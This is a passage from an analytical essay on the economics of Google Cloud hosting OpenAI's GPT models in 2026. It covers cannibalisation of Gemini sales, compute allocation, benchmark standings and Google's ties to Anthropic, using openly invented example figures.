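Customers would have to buy a lot of GPT through Google to change Google Cloud's results much. Suppose they bought $1 billion of it each quarter, on top of what they already spent there. That would add about 3.3% to the third quarter's revenue if Google recorded the sales gross, or about 1.3% if it recorded them net, with the same invented split. At h = 20, the profit on the model would be $200 million, or 1.8% of the quarter's operating income. If all these customers would otherwise have used another cloud, the surrounding services would bring the gain to $500 million.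 If they would all have used Gemini, Google's profit would fall by $300 million.

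## Whether selling GPT takes business from Gemini

Cannibalisation happens when a company's sales of one product replace its sales of another. If the electricity supplier would have used Gemini to investigate billing disputes, but finds GPT in Model Garden and uses that instead, GPT has cannibalised a Gemini sale. Google keeps the customer but probably earns less from it.

If Model Garden didn't offer GPT, the supplier might build its assistant on AWS to get it. Google would lose the Gemini work whether the supplier used GPT on Google Cloud or on AWS, but if the supplier went to AWS, Google would also lose the database, storage and computing sales that go with the assistant.

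### How many Gemini sales Google can afford to lose

Let s be the share of hosted GPT sales that would otherwise have been Gemini sales. If ten customers each buy $100 of GPT through Google and four of them would otherwise have bought Gemini, s is 40%. As in the earlier example, Google's profit per $100 of model spending is g on Gemini, h on hosted GPT, and a on the surrounding services it would lose if the customer left.

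1. When GPT replaces Gemini, Google earns h instead of g and sells the surrounding services either way. Its profit changes by h − g.
2. When the customer would otherwise have gone to another cloud, Google gains h + a.
3. The average gain per sale is therefore s(h − g) + (1 − s)(h + a), which simplifies to **h − s·g + (1 − s)·a**.

Hosting pays when this is above zero, which means that **s < (h + a)/(g + a)**.

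With g = 50, h = 20 and a = 30, the limit is 50/80, or 62.5%. Each sale taken from Gemini costs Google $30 and each customer kept from another cloud brings in $50, so three customers kept make up for five Gemini sales lost. The limit changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption (g = 50 throughout) | h | a | Highest s at which Google breaks even |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The original example | 20 | 30 | 62.5% |
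| Google earns its average cloud margin on GPT | 14 | 30 | 55% |
| No surrounding services are at stake | 20 | 0 | 40% |
| Google loses money on GPT itself | −10 | 30 | 25% |

Google as a whole can gain from selling GPT even if Gemini loses many sales. Morningstar estimates that sales of Gemini through its API (the interface other companies' software uses to send it requests) are about $15 billion a year, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. If customers bought $4 billion of GPT a year through Google and 62.5% of that replaced Gemini sales (s = 62.5%), Google would only break even, and the team selling Gemini would lose $2.5 billion of sales, about a sixth of the API total.

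### Which customers would switch

The formula assumes that every GPT customer who wouldn't have used Gemini would have left for another cloud. But some would have kept their systems on Google Cloud and bought GPT directly from OpenAI, so Google gains only h from each of them. Suppose that of 100 sales, 40 replace Gemini, 30 replace direct purchases from OpenAI and 30 would have gone to another cloud. Google loses $1,200 on the first group, gains $600 on the second and gains $1,500 on the third. Its net gain is $900, or $9 per sale, half the $18 that the formula gives for s = 40%. Some customers would otherwise have bought Claude from Google, and their choice of GPT probably makes little difference to Google's profit.

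Nobody outside Google can measure what share of its GPT sales would otherwise have gone to Gemini, and Google can't know until customers start buying. The share probably depends on how close the two models are. If GPT can do a job that Gemini can't, a customer who needs it done will get GPT somewhere, whether or not Google sells it, so few of those sales would have been Gemini's. If the models are nearly equal, a customer may slightly prefer GPT, but not enough to sign another contract for it. That customer stays with Gemini until Google Cloud offers GPT too. If Gemini is clearly better, few customers will buy GPT at all.

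GPT is likely to take the most business from Gemini when the two are about equally good, and a better Gemini could make the deal cost Google more. The share of GPT use that replaces Gemini is also likely to be high inside Google's own products. A developer who opens Antigravity has already come to Google for a coding tool, and would often have used Gemini there if GPT weren't available.

### What the formula leaves out

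The same work costs different amounts on different models. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, puts the average cost of a test task at $7.76 on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and $6.25 on GPT-6 Astra. A customer who moved $100 of such work from Carbon to Astra would spend about $81.

But Google also launched Carbon at half price, with no confirmed end date for the discount. In the example, $100 of Gemini use at full price costs Google $50 to provide. At half price, Google would make no profit on that use, so it would lose no immediate profit if the customer switched to GPT. Google may offer such discounts to win customers who will pay full price later, in which case it would lose that future profit if they switched.

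Usage data matters less here than it would in a consumer product. Pogorelec reports that Google has promised not to train foundation models on what business customers send, so Google doesn't lose training data when a customer uses GPT instead of Gemini. Google would still lose some feedback from working with the customer, such as complaints about the kinds of billing dispute that Gemini gets wrong. But it can presumably see from its invoices which customers buy GPT and how much, and its sales staff can ask them why.

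Google could lose a customer to GPT for years because developers get used to the model they build with. A team that writes its instructions and tests around GPT has to redo some of that work to return to Gemini, and most of the companies in VentureBeat's survey that had replaced a model needed at least a few more weeks of engineering. OpenAI described Google Cloud as a destination for "the developers and data scientists" who build AI systems, the people Google would most like to get used to Gemini.

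Selling GPT could hurt or help Gemini's reputation. Some buyers may take it as a sign that Google's own model isn't good enough, while others may trust Google more because it lets them compare the two. OpenAI also receives part of each payment and can spend it on better models, which could reduce Gemini's sales later.

Google Cloud's accounts don't reliably show whether selling GPT hurts Gemini's business. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, points out that the division's reported margins exclude the training costs of Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that makes Gemini. Google Cloud could therefore report a healthy profit even if GPT took so many sales that Gemini no longer earned back its training costs.

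### Confidence or retreat

Leone, the Moor Insights analyst, told Fried that he sees the deal as a sign of Google's confidence in Gemini, which must now compete for customers who can see OpenAI's models "right next to it". He also doesn't think the deal necessarily hurts Gemini, since customers will still pay Google for its platform, data services and security whichever model they choose.

That last argument gives more reason to think Google Cloud will be fine than to think Gemini will. A customer who switches from Gemini to GPT would have paid for the platform anyway, so Google still loses g − h.

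SemiAnalysis took a much harsher view of Gemini. On 7 August 2026, two and a half months before the OpenAI deal, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (GCP is Google Cloud Platform) that DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab". They put its odds of ever again making the best model at zero. They also argued that DeepMind and Google Cloud had been fighting over computing capacity and that Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, had won.

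Their immediate evidence was a reorganisation Google had announced two days earlier. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had led it since, gave up day-to-day management. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over. Jeff Dean, one of Gemini's leaders and a former chief scientist of Google, left to start a company, Discovery Loop. Three other senior figures, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, joined him. Alphabet's shares fell by 4% to 5% that day, according to the newsletter The Business Engineer.

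The Business Engineer reports that two other well-known researchers had already left in a single week in June: Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper for Anthropic. Kan and colleagues added that most of Gemini's best specialists in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, had recently left.

DeepMind was still hiring more people than it lost, but it was growing more slowly. Fortune (2026), citing data from the firm Zeki, reports that in the second quarter of 2023 the laboratory hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, compared with about two in the third quarter of 2026. Headcount doesn't measure the effect of losing someone like Dean.

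The other evidence was the quality of Google's models. Kan and colleagues considered Gemini 3 Pro arguably the best model in the world in November 2025, but by August 2026 they ranked Gemini eighth or ninth. They called Gemini 3.5 Flash a flop and wrote that Google had "silently canceled" Gemini 3.5 Pro. Industry gossip had put 3.5 Pro at about the level of Claude Opus 4.5, which was by then well behind the best models. They considered Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google released in the meantime, generally worse than models from Meta and xAI and the best open models from China.

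They also estimated that Gemini was bringing in $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. They expected Google Cloud to reach an annual rate of more than $73 billion from other companies' AI by the end of 2027, and another $120 billion from selling its TPU chips. The comparison is skewed because it sets Gemini's sales in mid-2026 against a forecast for a year and a half later. Chip sales also make up more than 60% of the forecast, and Google can sell chips to Anthropic without selling GPT to its cloud customers. But even a much smaller gap would give Google's managers a reason to listen to Kurian.

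Kan and colleagues considered whether Google could recover if new leaders started afresh and perhaps bought a young AI company. They dismissed the idea because they blamed Google's troubles on its slow, cautious culture, which they thought new leaders wouldn't fix.

Counterpoint Research's *Google’s AI Strategy is in its own ‘Discovery Loop’* (2026), published three days later, interpreted the same reorganisation differently. It described Google's gap as commercial rather than technical, and said DeepMind had turned from a research laboratory into a business with its own profits and losses. Hassabis became chairman, and Kavukcuoglu now reports to Pichai. On this account, the test would be Gemini 4 and how many businesses bought it. If DeepMind has to answer for its sales, it would have more reason to object when Google Cloud sells GPT. That doesn't fit easily with the idea that Google had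 given up on Gemini.

### Gemini after August

The prediction about quality proved wrong within three months. On 30 September, Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That matched GPT-6 Astra's score and was 23 points above that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model in the same class. Only selected users could try Argon at first.

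Four weeks later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its index with harder tests and more private questions. Neither model had changed, but Argon now scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Google had announced the OpenAI deal six days earlier, on 21 October, when its best model was still tied with OpenAI's on the old version.

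Gemini 4 Carbon arrived on 28 October and immediately took first place in the index with a score of 59. Artificial Analysis found that it led four of the nine tests, including those for scientific research and factual knowledge. It came second on a separate index of coding agents, an area where Google had usually done poorly, with 59 against 62 for Claude Opus 5.5. When it didn't know an answer, it guessed wrong 11% of the time, compared with 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. Carbon trailed several models, including Grok 4.7, on office-style knowledge work. Google made it available to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).

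Carbon lost first place within three weeks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and the new GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November.

| Date in 2026 | Test | Best Gemini model | Best OpenAI model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 30 September | Intelligence Index, older version | 53 (Argon) | 53 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| 27 October | Intelligence Index v5 | 50 (Argon) | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) |
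| 28 October | Intelligence Index v5 | 59 (Carbon) | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| 17 November | Intelligence Index v5 | 60 (Carbon) | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| 26 November | GDPx | 10.9% (Carbon) | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The last row comes from SemiAnalysis's own test of 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says of the August forecast, "Clearly we were wrong." It still describes Gemini as decisively behind Anthropic and OpenAI on the hardest professional work, with Carbon fifth and the highly praised Gemini 4 Neon sixth.

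Users of Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, preferred Gemini to OpenAI's models. Carbon and Argon came first and second in the week of 9 to 15 November, with 1,526 and 1,522 points, close enough to count as a tie, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Models from Meta and Anthropic filled the other places in the top eight, so OpenAI had none. Arena measures what people prefer, which may matter more for a customer-service assistant than for chip design.

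By late 2026 Gemini was close to GPT on broad tests, ahead in Arena's votes and well behind on some of the hardest tasks. If selling GPT takes the most business from Gemini when the two perform similarly, Google had more to lose from hosting GPT in November than Kan and colleagues' August article suggests.

OpenAI's cheaper models may be the bigger threat. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of its cost per task, or roughly $0.94. Carbon costs $7.76 per task, or about $3.88 at half price, so a business that accepts a slightly lower score would save a lot by switching. Google's October list had the earlier GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55, and the companies hadn't said when 6.2 would reach Google Cloud.

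This evidence doesn't settle whether Google agreed to sell GPT because it expected Gemini to stay competitive or because it expected to lose customers otherwise. Gemini's recovery shows that Google hadn't stopped competing, but Google Cloud could still have won the argument over what it may sell. The dates don't help much either. Google presumably knew how good Carbon was when it announced the deal a week before the launch, but talks with OpenAI could have started at any time after April, including the months when Gemini looked weakest.

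### Why total token use can't show the effect

Gemini's use has grown quickly. Customers sent 7 billion tokens a minute through Google's own model APIs in the third quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). Kan and colleagues give 10 billion for the following quarter, then 16 billion and 22 billion for the next two. In the third quarter of 2026 the rate was nearly 32 billion, up 40% from the previous quarter.

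Google added six billion tokens a minute in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and about nine billion in the third. Kan and colleagues had cited the drop in percentage growth, from 60% in the first quarter to 38% in the second, as a sign of trouble, but the percentage fell mainly because the second quarter started from a higher base.

The 32 billion figure predates the deal, so it can't be used to judge whether GPT is hurting Gemini. The next figure may not help much either while so few customers have access to GPT.

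Even after a full launch, outsiders couldn't tell from Gemini's total use whether selling GPT had reduced it. Suppose Gemini's use rises from 32 billion to 42 billion tokens a minute in a quarter when Google sells GPT, but would have risen to 45 billion if Google didn't. Outsiders would see 31% growth and might call the deal harmless, although it had reduced Gemini's use by three billion tokens a minute. If Gemini's use instead fell because Anthropic had released a better model, they might wrongly blame the deal.

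Tokens are also a rough measure of work. In September, Artificial Analysis found that Argon produced an average of 62,000 tokens per test task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. A customer who upgrades to a Gemini model that reasons at greater length can raise the total without giving Google any new work. A billion tokens from a cheap model also bring in much less revenue than a billion from Carbon.

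Claude's history on Google Cloud has the same problem. Kan and colleagues wrote that Google's AI platform was doing much better than Gemini's own API, thanks to other companies' models such as Claude. That could mean Claude took business from Gemini, but Gemini's models were weak in those months, and many customers might have left Google altogether if it hadn't sold Claude.

Google could better measure whether selling GPT takes business from Gemini by giving similar customers access to GPT at different times and comparing how much Gemini they use. If it admits customers in batches, it may already be able to make a similar comparison. Outsiders could use the results only if Google published them.

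### The money that goes to OpenAI

The best long-run argument against the deal is that it helps fund a Google competitor. Under the made-up split used earlier, OpenAI receives $60 of every $100 customers spend on GPT through Google. OpenAI can use this money to train better models, and the new customers make those models easier to sell. Google might earn a little more in 2027 but face a stronger OpenAI in 2029.

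The usual reply is that OpenAI would reach most of these customers anyway. Fried notes that the Google deal lets OpenAI reach customers of all three big American clouds, and OpenAI also sells directly. If Google had refused, a company determined to use GPT could have bought it on AWS. OpenAI would have received about the same amount of money, and Amazon would have taken the cloud provider's share.

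This works for customers who would have bought GPT elsewhere, but not for those who would have stayed with Gemini. Their payments really are new income for OpenAI. The formula can include this with one more quantity, r, for the future profit that Google loses for each $100 of GPT sales that OpenAI wouldn't otherwise have made. Only the share s carries this cost, so the condition becomes:

**s < (h + a)/(g + a + r)**

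If r is 20, the limit in the original example falls from 62.5% to 50%. If r is 50, meaning each such sale costs Google as much later as the lost Gemini sale costs it now, the limit falls to about 38%. The reply also assumes that OpenAI would have reached the other customers just as soon without Google. A bank that needs months to approve a new supplier might have started using GPT a year later.

The extra money OpenAI gets looks small so far. Suppose customers buy $4 billion of GPT a year through Google and s is 40%. OpenAI then gains $1.6 billion in sales and keeps $960 million of it under the invented split. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded that amount every two days. The objection would be more serious if Google Cloud supplied a large part of OpenAI's revenue, as Amazon's and Google's clouds together do for Anthropic, and if many of those customers had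 come from Gemini.

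## Computing capacity that Gemini could have used

The examples so far have assumed that Google has a free chip for every request, but in 2026 it often didn't. While a chip is running GPT, it can't serve Gemini or train Gemini's successor, so Google can lose a Gemini sale by hosting GPT even when no customer switches. For example, an airline's GPT requests might fill machines that a retailer wanted for Gemini. Google's opportunity cost is what the chip would have earned in its best alternative use.

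### Profit per chip-hour

Google should look at its profit on each sale when it has chips to spare, but at its profit per chip-hour (one chip running for one hour) when it is short of them. Switching measures can make a different model the better choice.

In the earlier example, Google made $80 on $100 of Gemini use and $50 on $100 of GPT use. Each amount included $30 from surrounding services, which Google would have lost if the customer had left. Running the model cost $50 for Gemini and $20 for GPT. If each chip-hour costs Google $2.50, another invented figure, $100 of Gemini use takes 20 chip-hours and $100 of GPT use takes 8.

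| Use of the chip | Google's profit per chip-hour |
|---|---:|
| Standing idle | $0 |
| Running GPT, if $100 of use takes 20 chip-hours | $1.00 |
| Running Gemini | $4.00 |
| Running GPT, if $100 of use takes 8 chip-hours | $6.25 |
| Rented to a company that pays very well | $8.00 |

If the chips would otherwise be idle, hosting GPT earns Google $6.25 an hour per chip. If Google has to turn away the company that pays very well, serving GPT instead leaves it $1.75 an hour worse off per chip. GPT earns $2.25 an hour more per chip than Gemini. Google makes less on each GPT sale, but each sale uses fewer chips.

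That result depends on GPT needing only 8 chip-hours. If it needed 20, like Gemini, Google would lose $10 on the model and make $20 in total, or $1 per chip-hour. Each hour taken from Gemini would then cost Google $3. The result also changes for customers who would keep the surrounding services with Google anyway, since GPT at 8 chip-hours and Gemini would then both earn $2.50 per chip-hour.

Outsiders don't know how many chip-hours either model needs. Token counts aren't enough to work this out, because a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model, and neither company publishes the size of its best models.

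Training is harder to value. A chip-hour spent on the next Gemini brings in no revenue until that model is on sale, and the model may disappoint. 肖圆 (2026) makes this point about Google's internal budgeting in *谷歌AI人事动荡*, writing that a multi-year cloud contract is easy to value, while frontier research has no stable relation between input and output. A manager who ranked every use by this year's profit would keep cutting research, though Google's chief executive says the company doesn't work that way.

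### Pichai's interview on the day before the deal

In an interview Alex Kantrowitz published on the Big Technology Podcast on 20 October 2026, Sundar Pichai said that Google allocates computing to DeepMind's research and frontier models first, then plans for its other businesses (EconoTimes, *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*, 2026). He described this as "forgoing short-term revenues". Dominguez (2026), in *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours*, quotes him calling enough computing for the frontier "non-negotiable".

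Pichai had given investors the same order of priorities in July, as CRN's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* records. So although he had good reason to repeat the rule in October, he didn't invent it then to answer critics who said Google had given up on the frontier.

Pichai also said it would be "incredibly difficult" for a new customer to get capacity in 2027. Google plans its data centres two to three years ahead, so the computing it had in 2026 came from decisions he made in 2024, before the surge in agents. He said every company now wished it had planned for twice as much capacity. Kantrowitz relayed a second-hand remark, attributed to Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy, that cloud computing was sold out until 2028, and Pichai found it plausible, according to 龙 in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*.

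Google announced the next day that it would start serving a rival's models. Neither EconoTimes nor 龙, whose account is much longer, reports any discussion of selling competitors' models. The closest subject was an argument, popular with some investors, that Google should spend less on frontier models and rent out its TPUs (the AI chips it designs) at high prices. Pichai disagreed, saying that a company at the frontier sees new abilities earlier and needs good models to help build the next ones.

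He had been more direct in July, when, according to 肖圆, he told analysts that customers usually buy a complete solution in which the model is only one part, and that Google includes other companies' models in those solutions. That explains why Google might use some of its chips to run a rival's model, but not how many it would use.

If Google follows Pichai's rule, training gets its share of computing first, so GPT is unlikely to take capacity from training the next Gemini. GPT would compete for the remaining capacity with Google Cloud's other uses for it, such as running Gemini for businesses, running Claude, or renting out chips. Demand for those is strong, and Haranas reports that Kurian told investors in October that there was "extraordinary demand" for TPUs.

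Nobody outside Google can check how strictly it applies the rule. EconoTimes notes that Pichai gave no figure for the revenue Google gave up, the computing capacity it set aside for research or the number of cloud customers affected.

### The limits on Meta

In June 2026, Google was already limiting Meta's use of Gemini because it couldn't supply as much computing capacity as Meta wanted, according to a Financial Times report described in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). The shortage affected several clients, Meta especially. Three people familiar with the matter said Meta had told its staff to use tokens more efficiently. Google and Meta declined to comment.

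Meta had used Gemini to find scams and remove harmful content because it did this better than Meta's own Llama models. Meta also used it for coding and chatbots, according to Dent (2026) in *Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini AI for coding and chatbots*. Meta was already moving work to its newer model, Muse Spark, to depend less on outside suppliers. A customer that can't get enough Gemini has another reason to leave, so Google may lose more than the sales it turned down that month.

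This is the best evidence that chips used for another company's model could have earned money by running Gemini. Google wasn't yet hosting OpenAI's frontier models in June, so they didn't contribute to the limits. Claude may have, since Google was already running it for customers, but Constantin doesn't report what Google did with the computing capacity that Meta wanted.

The shortage continued into the autumn. Dominguez reports that customers used almost 25 trillion tokens of Gemini 4 Argon in its first 72 hours, about three times the figure for Gemini 3.0, and that Pichai said Google was short of capacity while serving them. But a few weeks later, Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at half price. A company with no spare chips would not normally cut prices, because lower prices attract more requests. Google may have had more capacity by then, or it may have wanted customers to try Carbon badly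 enough to turn down better-paying work.

### Who gets the chips inside Google

Google has had to choose between AI projects for years. In 2023 it merged its two main research groups, Google Brain and the original DeepMind, partly to pool their computing capacity. Demis Hassabis, who led the combined laboratory, told Fortune (2026) that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects.

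The argument later spread to the rest of the company. 肖圆 writes that, according to The Information, Google set up a committee in December 2025 to divide its computing capacity. It included the heads of Google Cloud, DeepMind, and search and advertising, along with the chief financial officer. Pichai told the podcast Cheeky Pint that he spends an hour a week on how Google allocates TPUs, and that he knows how much each project and team uses.

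DeepMind's researchers evidently didn't get all the computing capacity they wanted. The Information reported that the laboratory asked them to spend most of their time on one main project, which received its own computing allowance. A team that used up its allowance might have to borrow from another team and help it in return, for example by fixing bugs. In October Pichai defended some scarcity, saying that it pushes researchers to find more efficient methods, such as ones that need less memory.

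These reports don't necessarily contradict Pichai's rule, since DeepMind could get its computing before Google Cloud does and still have too little for every researcher's ideas. But getting computing first helps DeepMind less than it seems to if the committee sets its share low. Kan and colleagues said they had warned clients months before August that DeepMind was falling behind, and gave poor allocation of computing as one reason.

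### Why Noam Shazeer left

Some coverage of the October deal, notably in The Decoder, argued that serving rivals takes resources from the Gemini team and that this contributed to departures such as Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI.

Shazeer helped invent the transformer, the design behind most language models. He left Google in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI and returned in 2024 as part of a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. In June 2026, less than two years later, he announced that he was leaving again.

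There is little public evidence of why Noam Shazeer left Google. The Decoder reported at the time that he wrote, "It was a difficult decision to move on." The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* predicted that he would work on new model architectures at OpenAI, which suggests that the research attracted him. The Standard's *Google Gemini co lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO bound OpenAI* stressed that OpenAI was heading for a stock market listing, which could make its shares valuable. Both explanations are guesses, as is the one about computing.

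The October deal can hardly have caused Shazeer's move, which he announced about four months earlier, when Google wasn't yet running OpenAI's frontier models for customers. Google's other dealings with rivals are a more plausible cause, since by June it had been hosting Claude for years and renting computers to OpenAI since 2025. If DeepMind's researchers were borrowing computing from each other while Google sold it to Anthropic and OpenAI, some of them probably resented it, though nobody has shown that Shazeer did.

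Kan and colleagues listed departures and poor allocation as separate problems, and didn't say that one caused the other either. eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini* judged in June that the departures threatened confidence in Google's plans more than they had measurably slowed Gemini.

Jeff Dean's departure in August shows how easily computing can move from DeepMind to Google Cloud. Alphabet invested in his new company, Discovery Loop, and 肖圆 reports that Google Cloud supplies its computers. Dean and his colleagues used to share DeepMind's computing allowance and now have their own as Google Cloud customers.

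### How much capacity GPT needs

Google says that OpenAI's models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure, but hasn't published how many chips they use or what kind. OpenAI refers only to "high-performance infrastructure". The models probably used very few chips during the preview, because customers could only build and test with them.

The invented figures give a rough idea of what a full launch might require. If customers bought $4 billion of GPT a year through Google and each $100 took 8 chip-hours, Google would need 320 million chip-hours a year, or about 37,000 chips running day and night. At $2.50 an hour, they would cost $800 million, about 1% of Google Cloud's operating costs at the third quarter's rate. If each $100 took 20 chip-hours, it would need about 91,000 chips, costing $2 billion. Either number of chips would matter to a research team asking for a few thousand more,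 but Google Cloud as a whole could probably absorb it.

The cost could be higher if "dedicated" means that Google reserves certain machines for GPT, because Gemini couldn't use them when GPT demand falls at night. If the reserved chips are busy 60% of the time, for example, a profit of $6.25 per busy hour falls to $3.75 per reserved hour, which is less than the $4 Google would make by keeping the same chips busy with Gemini. But Google may only mean that it keeps OpenAI's models separate from other customers' systems, in which case it could still move machines between models as demand changes.

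How much capacity Gemini loses also depends on the type of chip. Google runs Gemini on TPUs, while SiliconANGLE's 2025 report on OpenAI's rental was about GPUs, the kind of chip Nvidia makes. If Google hosts GPT on GPUs, it mostly takes them from customers who would have rented them, and Gemini loses little straight away. GPT would still use electricity, data-centre space and money for new chips that Google could have put towards Gemini. If OpenAI has adapted GPT to run on TPUs, every TPU that runs GPT could have run Gemini instead.

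### OpenAI's own rental

Google and OpenAI haven't published how many machines OpenAI has rented from Google since 2025, so outsiders can't work out the size of the hosting deal from the rental.

The two deals also divide the risk differently. Google gets its rent whether or not OpenAI needs all the machines, but when it hosts GPT, it has to guess how many chips customers will need. Its customers get slow answers if it sets aside too few, and chips that Gemini could have used sit idle if it sets aside too many. OpenAI could take on some of that risk by guaranteeing a minimum payment, but the companies haven't said whether it does.

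The rental also means that hosting may need fewer additional chips than it appears to. Suppose the electricity supplier has been buying GPT from OpenAI, which answered its requests on machines rented from Google. If the supplier starts buying the same GPT through Google Cloud, the work moves from one set of Google's machines to another. Google needs no more chips than before if OpenAI gives up the rented machines this frees, but has to find more for the supplier if OpenAI uses them for other customers.

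### Whether customers pay for new capacity

The main counterargument is that Google's supply of chips isn't fixed. If customers sign long contracts, Google can build data centres that it wouldn't otherwise have risked building, and GPT helps to use capacity that would never have been available to Gemini.

Google's behaviour in 2026 partly supports this. In July it said it would temporarily lease computing from other companies because some of its own equipment would arrive late, according to Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers*. Pichai called this a deliberate choice to accept higher costs for a while to keep serving large customers and win multi-year contracts that would pay well later. Google had also agreed to pay SpaceX hundreds of millions of dollars, which Constantin attributes to Google's shortage of computing. Google was therefore willing to find more computing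 for customers instead of only dividing up what it had.

Leasing chips to run GPT can make sense even at a high price. If a leased chip-hour cost $5 instead of $2.50, running $100 worth of GPT would cost $40, and Google would make nothing on the model. It would still earn the $30 from surrounding services if the customer would otherwise have gone to another cloud.

New data centres take longer to build. A customer who signed a three-year contract in October 2026 could help justify a building that opens in late 2028 or 2029, when the contract would be close to its end. Until the building opened, the customer's requests would have to run on machines that Google had already planned or on leased ones. But Google would keep the building after the contract ended and could use it for Gemini.

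Shortages may limit Google more than money does. Pichai told Kantrowitz that a data centre depends on more than 2,000 inputs, including electricity, memory chips and electricians, and that a shortage of any one could hold up the rest, 龙 reports. Another signed contract won't produce more chips if Google can't get enough memory.

GPT also has to bring in contracts that Google wouldn't have won without it. Alphabet was already planning to raise its capital spending sharply in 2027, and at Google Cloud's annual conference Pichai said that half of Google's capital investment was going to the cloud business, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*. Customers who pay for GPT by the token make no commitment for next year, so they do little to justify a new data center. A bank that signs a larger commitment because GPT is in Model Garden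 gives Google more reason to build one, even if the bank ends up spending the money on Gemini.

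## How Google and other clouds treat rival models

Google had sold Anthropic's Claude for years before it agreed to sell GPT, and Claude competes with Gemini just as directly. Amazon and Microsoft also sell models from companies they compete with. If the reasons proposed for the OpenAI deal are right, they should also fit how Google treats Claude and where it lets other clouds sell Gemini.

### Google's money in Anthropic

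Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, with a contractual cap of 15%, according to court documents reported by Fortune (2026) in June. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion, the stake was worth roughly $135 billion. Google had also committed up to $40 billion more in April. After Anthropic's stock market listing, Google was expected to hold 13.7% and Amazon 14.7% (EconoTimes, 2026). Their shares generally carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of such shares are "primarily strategic business partners", and the shares generally gain a vote only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Google therefore profits if Anthropic does well, but can't use its shares to steer the company.

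Google's 13.7% stake in Anthropic reduces its loss when a customer chooses Claude over Gemini. In the earlier invented example, Google loses $30 of profit when a customer spends $100 on another company's model instead of Gemini, and that company receives $60. If that company is Anthropic and all $60 is profit, Google's share is about $8, so Google is still about $22 worse off.

The effect on the value of Google's stake in Anthropic could be much larger. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), so the $965 billion valuation was about 30 times its annualized revenue. At the same ratio, $60 of extra yearly sales would add about $1,800 to Anthropic's value and about $250 to Google's stake. But that is a one-off gain on paper, and investors might also value Alphabet lower because of the lost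 Gemini sales.

Anthropic is also a very large customer of Google Cloud. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google for computing, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It owes these sums even if it doesn't use the capacity, though it pays only as the clouds deliver it. Google's share equals about a fifth of Alphabet's backlog at the end of September. According to press reports, Google will supply 5 gigawatts of capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

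These bills are large even for Anthropic. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic spent about $9 billion, or 55% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would need almost seven years to cover Google's minimum, even if its entire computing budget went to Google. Google needs Claude to sell well, wherever customers buy it, so that Anthropic can pay.

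Some of the money also returns to Anthropic's backers, since Anthropic buys computing from companies that are among its shareholders and lenders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which are redacted in the published contracts. A company that buys Claude through Google may therefore bring Anthropic slightly closer to receiving more of Google's funding.

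Google's executives prefer to talk about customers' choice of models, even when asked about Anthropic, in which Google had a stake worth billions. When a reporter asked Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, about the companies' financial relationship, deSouza called it a "multi-layered partnership" and quickly turned to the range of models customers can pick from, according to an article on the news site BusinessGhana.

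### The two versions of Claude

Google runs one version of Claude and Anthropic runs another, but even Anthropic's version does its inference on Google Cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. Buying either version counts toward a customer's spending commitment.

| | Run by Google | Run by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who processes the customer's data | Google | Anthropic |
| Features | Lacks some of Anthropic's features | All of Anthropic's features, from launch |
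| Google's likely income from the model | A share of the token price, out of which it pays for the machines | A sales fee, plus Anthropic's rent for the machines |

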